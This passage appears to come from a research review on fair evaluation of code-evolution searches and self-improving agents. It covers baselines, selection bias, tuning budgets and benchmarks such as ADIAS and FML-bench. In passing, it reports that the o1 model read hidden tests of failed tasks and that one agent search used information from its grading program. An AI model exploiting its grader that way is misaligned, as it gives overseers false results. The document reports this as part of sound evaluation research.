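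Batch size is a clearer problem, and Musgrave and colleagues accept that the concern has a theoretical basis. Larger batches contain more pairs, which should help losses that compare images with each other. The researchers used batches of 32 to save computing time, then repeated the CUB200 test with batches of 256. FastAP rose from 63.2% to 66.5%, and Multi-Similarity with pair selection moved ahead of the contrastive loss, but only by about a point (68.5% to 67.6%).

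But they repeated only the bird test. According to *Multi-Similarity Loss with General Pair Weighting for Deep Metric Learning* (2019), batch size matters less for birds than for Stanford Online Products, where the method needs batches of more than 320. With batches of 20, the method found no informative pairs in over a fifth of training steps. Its score on Stanford Online Products in the re-evaluation may therefore be too low.

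A shared protocol can also leave a method without a result to compare. *Mean Field Theory in Deep Metric Learning* (2023) followed the 2020 protocol and omitted Proxy Anchor, a well-known loss, from its Stanford Online Products results because training with it failed to converge in those settings.

A blog post, *In deep metric learning, The improvements over time have been marginal?* (2020), objects that research is naturally slow and that the field did make important advances, such as building pairs and triplets directly from all the embeddings in a batch and choosing the most useful samples. This is compatible with the re-evaluation, where the contrastive loss that scored 68.1% used a 2006 formula with a much newer network and a better way of using each batch. The field had made progress, but little of it came from the new loss functions that the papers credited.

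### What later comparisons found to matter

In *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) did tens of thousands of training runs on four datasets. They tried 34 losses, kept the best 12 and averaged each result over three runs. The choice of pretrained network, the learning rates and the batch size all had large effects.

Some losses, such as ArcFace, add a trainable layer that sorts images into classes. Giving this layer the same low learning rate as the rest of the network often lowered MAP@R by more than 10 points. The 2020 study had avoided this mistake by tuning that layer's rate separately.

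The best loss depended on batch size. Losses with a class layer did better with small batches, but losses that compare images with each other overtook them at batch sizes of around 256 to 512. This finding, by a group that included Musgrave, who had led the 2020 study, supports the objection to the fixed batches of 32. On the bird and car datasets, however, the choice of loss made little difference. On CUB200, the new pretrained network did about as well without further training as with it, so this test now leaves little room to show that any training method is better.

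The triplet loss is not obsolete either. *Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven losses on five datasets and found the triplet loss among the stronger ones for telling similar classes apart.

Researchers have only partly changed their practices. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* notes that most papers still tune on the test set. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) adds extra network components to its main baseline so that these components can't explain why its new method scores higher, but it takes most other scores from the original papers. *CouCE* (2026) reports MAP@R, following the 2020 paper.

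### Counterparts in agent studies

Each of these faults has a rough equivalent in research on self-improving agents.

| Fault in metric learning | Counterpart in agent studies | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger network than the competitors | Newer language model than the comparison agent | Researchers can often run the old scaffold with the new model without retraining anything |
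| Larger embedding | More attempts or tokens per task | Making several attempts may be part of what the search discovered |
| Settings chosen on the test set | Agents chosen on the tasks that supply the final score | Agent tests often have only 50 to 200 tasks, so lucky scores can inflate the result more |
| Uninformative accuracy measure | Pass rate that leaves out cost and code quality | A program can compute MAP@R, but judging code quality takes human reviewers |
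| Badly implemented old baseline | Weak starting agent | A weak start can be deliberate, and its score can be accurate |

The last difference matters most for correcting the fault. The low contrastive scores understated how well an existing method performed, so the remedy was to implement the method properly and replace the scores. A weak starting agent's score doesn't need to be replaced, but it does need to be reported alongside the score of a well-tuned outside agent.

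## Automated search against random sampling and majority voting

The LSTM and the contrastive loss looked weak because researchers had tuned them too little. An automated search also needs a second kind of baseline, a simpler method given the same budget, such as asking the same language model for many programs and keeping the best one. In neural architecture search, random search had done about as well as specialized methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) made a similar comparison for code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly changes and combines earlier programs.

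### Two baselines that ignore scores until the end

The first baseline is independent sampling. The model writes each program from the same prompt, without seeing its earlier ones. A test program then runs them all and keeps the best.

The second is sequential sampling, for problems where a solution takes several steps.

1. The model writes 20 programs independently.
2. The search program picks three at random from those that ran without errors.
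3. It adds these programs and their scores to the prompt, and the model writes another 20.
4. After ten rounds, the process starts again from nothing.

Neither baseline favours good programs during the search. In step 2, a poor program that runs is as likely to be picked as an excellent one. The main rival, Sakana AI's open-source ShinkaEvolve, is much more complex. It keeps several separate populations, rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and switches between language models.

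### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

The first test used nine problems from the work on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's closed code-evolution system. In one, circle packing, a program must fit 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method could spend $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve's published results probably took a much larger budget, so they are included only for reference.

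| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
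| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied it on two and lost on three. That result is too close to rank sequential sampling against ShinkaEvolve, but it shows that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery gave it no clear advantage here.

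The test conditions don't seem to have disadvantaged ShinkaEvolve. Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern, and a ShinkaEvolve developer helped with the runs. The researchers adjusted several of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive at its defaults, while the baselines ran on settings that just seemed sensible.

The comparison's weak point is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. The number of problems on which random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve has also changed between versions of the study. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported eight of nine. Their research group's page for the workshop version (2025) gives seven for sequential sampling.

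For *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, planning data transfers between cloud servers, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three after one run but the highest when they kept the best of 40. A ranking from single runs therefore may not hold when the best of many runs is kept.

### Hints, starting programs and formulations

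Gideoni and colleagues also examined what people contribute before a search begins. In circle packing, the best result in the table is 2.63598. ShinkaEvolve's success in reaching it depended on its starting program and on expert hints in its prompt about what good and bad solutions look like:

- original starting program, with hints: 3 of 3 runs
- original starting program, without hints: 1 of 3 runs
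- minimal starting program, without hints: 3 of 3 runs

The first two results suggest that the hints helped, but three runs each is weak evidence. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, this split would still occur one time in five. The third result suggests that the hints mainly made up for an unhelpful starting program, and that a more developed starting program is not always better. The unhelpful program arranges the circles in rings, which may lead the search towards poor packings, while the minimal one places tiny circles at fixed points.

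The hints also didn't help other methods. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling reached 2.626 and sequential sampling 2.621, both worse than without hints. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. However, a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres let independent sampling reach 2.63598 within 1,000 programs.

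How people set up a problem mattered even more. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a few coefficients of a formula. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the formula so that it was easier to compute and had more coefficients. With the new formula, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement roughly 20 times AlphaEvolve's.

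### Scaffolds for competition mathematics

The second test is closer to what self-improving agents do, because the searches had to design scaffolds. Each scaffold used GPT-4.1-nano to answer AIME questions and could call the model up to ten times per question. Each search chose its best scaffold using the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each, and Gideoni and colleagues then tested that scaffold on the 30 questions from 2025.

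The study compared three searches: ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling of 50 scaffolds, and ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents. The hand-designed baseline was a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is used.

| Scaffold | 2024, three attempts | 2024, ten attempts | 2025, three attempts | 2025, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
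| Majority of 5 | 28.9% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 25.0% |
| Majority of 10 | 32.2% | 37.0% | 26.7% | 28.7% |
| Best from ADAS | 26.7% | 25.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Best from ShinkaEvolve | 34.4% | 29.7% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Best from independent sampling | 35.6% | 26.7% | 24.4% | 24.7% |

ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling appeared to beat the majority votes of five and ten on the scores that guided the search. On the 2025 questions, however, all three searches did worse than the vote of ten, which stayed within the searches' call limit. ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling did about as well as the vote of five.

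The ADAS result may partly reflect the model used to write its scaffolds, GPT-4o, since independent sampling used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gideoni and colleagues also tried Gemini in ADAS, but it often produced scaffolds that failed to run.

### How picking the best score inflates it

A simple model shows how much selection inflates the winner's score. Suppose the true scores vary between scaffolds with a standard deviation of τ, and the chance errors in measuring them have a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's lead over the average scaffold shrinks when someone measures it again:

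expected true lead = measured lead × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

For example, suppose 50 scaffolds have an average true score of 25%, and τ and σ are both 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The highest of 50 normal values is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score is about 34.5%. Only half of its 9.5-point lead over the average is real, so its true score is about 29.8%.

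Because the scores are noisy, the search also can't reliably pick the best of the 50 scaffolds, which would have a true score of about 31.7%. With four times as many attempts per scaffold, σ falls to 1.5 points. The selected scaffold would then have a measured score of about 32.5% and a true score of about 31.0%, so the search would pick a better scaffold but report a lower score.

The AIME results fit this pattern. When Gideoni and colleagues remeasured the scaffolds on the same 2024 questions, the winning scaffold from independent sampling fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, and ShinkaEvolve's fell from 34.4% to 29.7%. The two majority votes, which nobody had selected for their scores, both rose by about 5 points.

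In the remeasured scores, the majority votes fell by 8 to 9 points from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, while ShinkaEvolve's scaffold fell by 4 and the independent sample's scaffold by 2. If the two scaffolds had specialized in the 2024 questions, they should have fallen further than the votes, so most of their apparent overfitting was luck in the original measurement.

### Testing the best candidates again

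Measuring every scaffold precisely would cost too much. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points would take over 60 attempts per question, 20 times the usual number. One ordinary evaluation already costs $1 to $10. They recommend an evaluation cascade, which tests every scaffold on a small set of attempts and retests only the promising ones on a larger set.

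The Darwin Gödel Machine saves money in a similar way by giving only its strongest agents all 200 tasks. But an agent's final score includes its results on the 60 tasks used to select it for the full test, so any luck on those tasks stays in the score. Running the agent again on all 200 tasks would remove that luck.

For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 attempts in total, 95% intervals and the probability of improvement:

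P(A beats B) = share of comparisons that A wins + ½ × share of ties

A value near 0.5 means neither method is reliably better. The value for ShinkaEvolve against independent sampling was 0.49. To compare several methods at once, the paper introduces the probability of dominance, the chance that one method scores higher than all the others, with ties divided among the winners.

With the cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold that scored 29.0% on the 2025 questions, up from 24.7% and about the same as the vote of ten, which scored 28.7%. So better measurement helped the search match a simple human design, but not beat it.

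Attempting each of 30 questions ten times reduces the effect of random variation in the answers, but the score still depends on which 30 questions were chosen. Attempting 300 different questions once each would take the same number of attempts and give better evidence about how a scaffold performs on new questions.

### ADAS and the value of earlier designs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced the search method usually called ADAS. The search starts with an archive of known designs, such as having several copies of a model debate an answer.

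1. A designer agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes it as code.
2. It reviews its design twice to check that the idea is new.
3. The search program tests the new agent, and the designer fixes errors, up to five times.
4. The new agent joins the archive with its score.

The designer never changes, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine ablation where the starting agent made every edit. A review on the blog emptysqua.re describes the designer's agents as about a dozen lines of Python, written by GPT-4, that call GPT-3.5.

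The growing archive should help the designer learn from its earlier attempts. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by showing the designer either every earlier design, only the seven agents it began with, or the seven best so far. The table gives the selected agents' scores on held-out questions, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Best starting agent | Designer sees all designs | Designer sees only the starting agents | Designer sees the seven best |
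|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths in several languages (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The designer did worse when it was shown its full archive of earlier designs than when it was shown none of them. Most of the 3.7-point gap comes from the maths test, where results varied by several points between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the full archive showed no sign of helping on any of the four tests. Perhaps being asked for new ideas leads the designer away from good designs as the list grows, although El and colleagues did not test this.

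Automated design beat the starting agents here by 6.9 points on average when the designer did not use its history. The improvement came from sampling many designs and choosing one, which is the same procedure as the independent baseline. El and colleagues also found that automated design recovered its cost on only two of the four tests, after about 15,000 questions.

### Tuning the constants in one program

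Evolution can improve a program by changing its method or by adjusting its numbers, such as a step size or the number of restarts. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of change. They collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical problems and programming contests.

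They took 36 programs from partway through these runs. For each one, a language model listed up to eight constants worth tuning, and an automatic tuner tried 24 combinations of values while the rest of the code stayed fixed. They define the tuning gap as:

tuning gap = best score of the whole run − best score from tuning one program's constants

If the gap is zero or negative, tuning alone would have done as well as the rest of the run. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the result with the run's final best score for 15 of them, and tuning matched or beat that score in 13. On one Heilbronn problem, which asks for points that don't form small triangles, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

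So on the mathematical problems, a tuner using little compute could often have replaced the later rounds of evolution, but not the early rounds, which produced the programs it tuned. The comparison also favours tuning somewhat, because nobody tuned the constants of the final programs. With the same 24 trials, some of those programs might have regained the lead, as the LSTM did.

Other measurements suggest the searches wasted effort. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Adjusting constants was the most common type of edit, but changing the method, improving efficiency and using new software libraries were more likely to raise the score.

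The contest problems had separate private tests, so Pelleriti and colleagues could also check for overfitting. In 9 of 30 cases, the final program scored better than the first on the public tests but worse on the private ones. Most of these losses were small, but three exceeded 200 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

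### Tasks where building on earlier work helped

The third domain in the study by Gideoni and colleagues was ten machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, on six of them. Feedback from earlier attempts clearly mattered on these tasks. Independent sampling did worse than AIDE on most of them, and both baselines needed an extra step in which the model repaired its program until it ran, because first attempts almost always failed.

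The clearest evidence for building on earlier work comes from *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026). Over 1,750 runs, it compared editing the best version so far with going back to the original every time, using the same number of evaluations for each method. Editing the best version gave 23.8 points higher accuracy across seven tasks.

For example, in one task the model had to write a prompt for sorting items into 12 categories, but the exact category names appeared only in the feedback on failures, which covered four failures per round. A search that restarted from the original prompt each round always got the same four, which covered only two categories. A search that kept its best prompt solved those cases, so it got different failures in the next round.

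Yang and Shi also gave the restarting search a summary of all its failures, with the correct answers. The restarting search still scored 15.7 points lower than a search that kept its best version and saw four failures at a time. They acknowledge that they built most of these tasks so that the model had to learn rules from feedback, which favours a search that builds on its earlier progress. But repairing an agent from its failure logs is a similar problem.

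*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept producing better programs, while prompting alone improved little after the first few.

These results support the simple method of keeping the best version and editing it. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) used only this method, without an archive or separate populations. On circle packing, it beat repeated sampling and reached the best published result, 2.635983, with a small open model. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly.

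In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) used the same simple method as a baseline for 30 search designs. They generated more than 3.1 million programs across 12 combinations of model and problem, and found that no design was reliably best. Occasionally picking an older program helped in some cases and hurt in others. Versions of the elaborate OpenEvolve system generally did worse than simpler designs.

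Researchers should therefore compare a search for a better coding agent with at least two simple baselines: independent sampling and repeated editing of the best version. The greedy ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored about 10 points below the full system, is close to the repeated-editing baseline.

### From short programs to large codebases

None of these studies tested agents that repair software in large projects, and there are several reasons why their results might not carry over.

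A model can write a complete circle-packing program in one answer, so a lucky sample can solve the whole problem. A coding agent has more parts, and some improvements help only after others have been made. *ADIAS* (2026), which compares ways of designing agents automatically, found that searching over an agent's full code can reach higher scores than searching over prompts but is much harder. Independent sampling might do poorly in such a large space.

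Random sampling might also do well if the starting agent is weak. In the ELITE run described earlier, almost any single edit of the starting agent achieved most of the total gain. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a run in which all 80 new agents were independent edits of the starting agent, which would show how much of the 30-point gain needed evolution.

Noise is probably a bigger problem for coding agents than for mathematical programs. A program can check a circle packing exactly, but an agent's score changes between runs and takes far more resources to measure. The warning about selecting candidates that scored well by chance therefore applies to coding agents better than the finding that random sampling is competitive.

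Majority voting carries over least well to agents. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that voting added only 0 to 2 points for multi-step agents, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on single-step answers. An early wrong step tends to lead an agent to the same wrong answer each time, and voting can't correct that. Code changes are also harder to count as votes than AIME answers, because two correct repairs can look different. The nearest equivalent is to make several attempts and choose one by running tests, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent already does.

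## Giving a hand-designed agent the same tuning as the search

In these comparisons, researchers usually don't tune the hand-designed agent, while the search tries dozens of versions of its own. To find out how much of the search's lead comes from the extra tries, researchers have to tune the hand-designed agent too, as they did with older designs in language modelling and metric learning.

### What has to be equal

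| Condition | What equal treatment requires | A comparison that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The same model version in both agents | The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet against OpenHands with an older model |
| Candidates tried | As many variants of the hand-designed agent as the search tested | 80 new agents against one unchanged OpenHands |
| Development tasks | Both sides adapt to the same tasks, and neither adapts to the tasks behind the final score | The Huxley-Gödel Machine's 8,000 practice attempts against SWE-agent's existing configuration |
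| Feedback | The same logs, scores and hidden tests | The o1 model read the hidden tests of tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had failed |
| Time limit | The same limit in development and in the final test | SICA's five minutes against published scores without that limit |
| Attempts per task | The same number, and the same way of choosing among them | Up to three solutions against one |

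Equal tuning includes equal access to feedback, which is easy to overlook. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had an unchanged agent attempt each Terminal-Bench task five times. The score averaged 72.3% across three models when the model chose among its own attempts, and 82.0% when the hidden tests were used to choose. A search that reads hidden tests only during development gets less direct help than that, but whoever tunes the hand-designed agent should be able to read them too.

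Researchers also have to decide how to measure the budget. *HarnessX* (2026) gives its multi-stage search and a simpler single-agent search the same number of rounds, which favours whichever method does more work per round. A dollar limit that covers both model use and running experiments is harder to exploit.

Agents with the same limit may still use different amounts of it. In *MLExpert* (2026), several models designed scaffolds for answering AIME questions, with at most ten model calls per question. One scaffold averaged 3.5 calls and another 8.7. The scaffold that averaged 3.5 still beat a fixed majority vote on competition years that the search had not used. None of the searches that Gideoni and colleagues tested had clearly done this.

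### The expected best of n trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for how much a number of trials is worth. Suppose researchers try many random settings of one system and record each score. If they had tried only n of them, the best score would on average be:

expected best of n = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F(v−)ⁿ]

The sum runs over every score v that occurred. F(v) is the share of trials that scored at most v, and F(v−) is the share that scored below v. The chance that all n trials score at most v is F(v)ⁿ, and the chance that they all score below v is F(v−)ⁿ. Subtracting the second chance from the first gives the chance that the best score is exactly v.

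In an invented example, a search tests 80 variants of its agent, and the best scores 55% on the development tasks. Researchers then try 80 random combinations of prompts and settings for a hand-designed agent. Sixty combinations score 45%, sixteen score 50% and four score 55%.

| Trials of the hand-designed agent | Chance that the best is 45% | Chance that the best is 50% | Chance that the best is 55% | Expected best | Search's lead in points |
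|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 46.5% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.1% | 51.7% | 3.3 |
| 80 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 54.9% | 0.1 |

With one tuning trial, the hand-designed agent scores 8.5 points below the agent found by the search. With 80 trials it matches that agent, without any change to its basic design. The first ten trials close more than half of the gap.

If the hand-designed agent and the search get the same number of trials, they have a similar chance of getting a lucky score on the development tasks, but researchers still need held-out tasks to see which agent is better.

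The formula also assumes independent trials. It fits the randomly tuned baseline but not a self-improvement search, where each new agent builds on an earlier one. The only direct way to estimate a search's expected result is to run the whole search several times.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and they derived an unbiased alternative. In a follow-up, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. For comparing agents, the choice of estimator probably matters less than giving the baseline more than one trial.

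Which method scores higher can depend on the number of tuning trials. In one 2019 experiment, a simple statistical classifier had a higher expected score than a neural network with fewer than ten trials, but a lower one with more. A claim that one of them is better is therefore incomplete without the number of trials.

### Human effort before the study

The formula covers only recorded trials. Developers of a hand-designed agent have usually tried many versions before a study begins, and they rarely publish a count. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that only 10% gave the number of tuning trials.

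They also tried to estimate the unreported effort behind one published question-answering model. The expected best score matched the published one only after 55 random trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor. They suspect the model's developers had combined intuition with extensive tuning and reported neither. But this method only roughly converts that effort into a number of random trials, and it can't measure how much earlier researchers had contributed by learning which settings were worth trying.

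There is still a good argument for counting this effort. If the question is whether machines design agents more efficiently than people do, giving 80 extra trials to an agent that people have already spent years on is not equal treatment. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours and a limited number of model calls to build a new agent. The agents they built rarely matched human-built ones such as OpenHands, whose developers had no such time limit.

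*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the human effort is at least roughly known. The authors' company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing a research agent, which scored 0.749 on a set of machine-learning and programming tasks. An eight-day search started from a pared-down agent that scored 0.703 and reached 0.778. Every agent had the same dollar limits. The search gained 0.075 in total, but the company's own agent was already 0.046 above the starting point, so the search improved on it by 0.029.

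The search had chosen its agents on those tasks, so the comparison on four outside benchmarks is fairer. There the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. Comparing eight days with two years overstates the time saved, though. The human-built agent also proposed the edits, so the final agent depended on those two years of work too.

The argument against counting past effort is that the work is already done. Anyone can download OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent, so a person choosing an agent today has no reason to favour a worse one because it took less work to build. Developers also did much of that work for other models and tasks. Automated searches draw on earlier human work too, because the language models that propose edits have learned from code that people wrote.

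A workable compromise is to equalize tuning during the study and describe any earlier tuning in words, including who built the hand-designed agent, for which model and over how long. This leaves the hand-designed agent with an advantage of unknown size, but a search meant to improve on what people already have needs to overcome that advantage.

### Three ways to run the comparison

The simplest protocol isolates the value of rewriting code by tuning the hand-designed agent without changing its code. An ordinary optimizer varies the agent's prompts and settings, such as the step limit or the amount of output shown to the model, for as many trials as the search had. If the search still produces a better agent, as measured on held-out tasks, the advantage must come from a change that tuning could not make, such as adding a new tool.

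Researchers can instead start the same search from the hand-designed agent, as some of the studies with mini-SWE-agent did. The gain then measures how much the search adds to human design. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran three searches from each of four published agents for navigation, robot control and answering questions about a building.

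On held-out navigation episodes, the agent MapGPT improved from 39.4% to between 44.4% and 46.0%, depending on the search. Two searches independently made edits that let it tolerate small errors in elevation, and these edits produced most of the gain. Another navigation agent, SmartWay, gained 4.0 points on the episodes that one search used but lost 9.0 on held-out ones, which shows that a search can overfit even when it starts from a strong agent. In another SmartWay run, the search used information from the program that graded it, so the researchers excluded the result.

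The third protocol crosses both starts with search and no search, which gives four scores. It shows how much the search's gain depends on where it began. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Anthropic's agent already supply three of the four, although on slightly different task sets:

| Starting agent | Without search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file editor | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | 49% | Nobody has run this |

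If the missing score were 52%, the search would mainly catch up with human design. If it were 65%, the search would add a lot to a good agent, and the weak start would have held the search back. The 30-point gain and the comparison with OpenHands are consistent with either score.

All four scores have to come from the same tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran searches from weak and strong starting agents, but on different tasks. On Terminal-Bench, they started from an agent with only a bash tool. They ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best agent, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search.

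They then used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and started from VISTA, a specialized agent. The agent could rewrite its scaffold during each game. With Claude Opus 4.8, this scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for repeated attempts under the same limit on actions. The success may be due to the stronger start, the harder games, their richer feedback or the fact that each scaffold had to work for only one game.

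Even this strong starting agent was weaker than it could have been, because the researchers had switched off VISTA's ability to update its own memory, which is part of the published design. With memory updates restored, VISTA scored 59.3, so the gain over the complete hand-designed agent was still large, at 18.2 points instead of 34.2.

### ADIAS: ten rounds for every search

*ADIAS*, from August 2026, compares its search with four others and a hand-designed agent. Each search had ten rounds of 15 practice episodes. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, designed the agents and performed the tasks. The researchers chose each method's best agent using validation tasks and then tested it on held-out ones.

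| Method | What it can change | Customer service | Household tasks | Crafting game | Online shopping | Science tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed agent | Nothing | 75.0 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 52.2 |
| SkillOpt | Written instructions | 12.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 30.1 | 20.4 |
| AHE | Certain parts of the scaffold | 56.2 | 78.4 | 35.0 | 57.3 | 42.6 | 53.9 |
| Meta-Harness | All code | 43.8 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 40.0 |
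| DGM-Hyperagents | All code | 59.4 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| ADIAS | All code | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 78.4 |

Being free to change all the code did not reliably help. Meta-Harness did worse than the more restricted AHE on all five tests and averaged 12 points below the hand-designed agent. DGM-Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, beat the hand-designed agent on three tests and lost to it on two. The paper's explanation is that useful agents are rare among all possible programs, so a search with a small budget may not find them.

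ADIAS won all five tests, but before its first round it searched the web for public information about each task, including likely mistakes and useful mechanisms. Without this step, it scored 75.0 on customer service, the same as the hand-designed agent, and 61.0 on the crafting game, below DGM-Hyperagents. It still led on household tasks, with 82.8. ADIAS also used more tokens to design its agents than the other methods did (8.1 million on customer service, compared with 4.7 million for DGM-Hyperagents), so the methods did not have equal token budgets even though each ran for ten rounds.

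Nobody tuned the hand-designed agent. This mattered most when the researchers repeated the customer-service test with other models. The agent scored between 71.9% and 84.4% with three models but 15.6% with Hy3-Preview. Something in its scaffold evidently didn't suit that model, and the researchers might have found the problem with a few trials. Across all four models, ADIAS led by an average of 24 points, but without Hy3-Preview the average lead was 9 points.

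The study included a suitable tool for tuning the hand-designed agent, SkillOpt, which improves an agent's written instructions without changing its code. The agent SkillOpt produced solved none of the household tasks, apparently because the starting agent had no memory and SkillOpt could not add one. The hand-designed agent had a memory, so running SkillOpt on it would have been a good example of the first protocol.

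### FML-bench and AIE-Bench: shared conditions built into the test

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents that do machine-learning research. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and none could see the test data. Each had 100 steps per task, where a step was one run of the validation program. Each agent attempted all 18 tasks three times, for a total of 324 attempts.

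The most complex strategy, a four-stage tree search called The AI Scientist v2, had the highest average improvement, at 0.193 of the possible range. Autoresearch, a simpler strategy that keeps a change if it improves the validation score, reached 0.192. Another complex tree search came last. Complexity therefore brought little or no advantage once the agents shared a model, an editor and a step limit. People designed all six strategies, so this was not a test of self-improvement.

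The step limit did not cap the number of model calls an agent could make between steps, so some agents could use more than others. This probably did not determine the ranking, since the study found no significant association between token use and results.

*AIE-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, compares meta-agents, which propose changes to a target agent. The target can be another agent or the meta-agent itself, and the tasks involve using a terminal and calling tools. The benchmark fixes the target's starting scaffold, the parts the meta-agent may edit and the number of trials (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *AgentSWE*). This makes it fairer to rank meta-agents, but the size of a gain still depends on how good the fixed scaffold is.

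*AgentSWE* includes five tasks of a similar kind, in which coding agents try to improve a working agent. Like *HarnessOpt-Bench*, it measures each gain as a share of the gap between the starting score and 100%.

On held-out cases, only 13 of 25 runs beat the starting agent, about as many as one would expect by chance if the changes made no difference. No coding agent closed more than 5% of the gap on average.

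### The cheapest useful version

Authors may object that they can't afford equal tuning when one search costs $22,000. They often don't need all of it. As Dodge and colleagues point out, if the system with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger budget will not change the conclusion. Researchers can therefore stop as soon as the hand-designed agent has done well enough:

1. Run the hand-designed agent once with the same model, tasks and limits as the final agent of the search. If it clearly wins, no tuning is necessary.
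2. If it loses or the result is close, try ten variants of its prompts and settings on about 60 development tasks. Then compare the best variant with the search's agent on held-out tasks.
3. If the search's agent still leads, and the paper claims that it surpasses human design, give the hand-designed agent the full number of trials or start the search from it.

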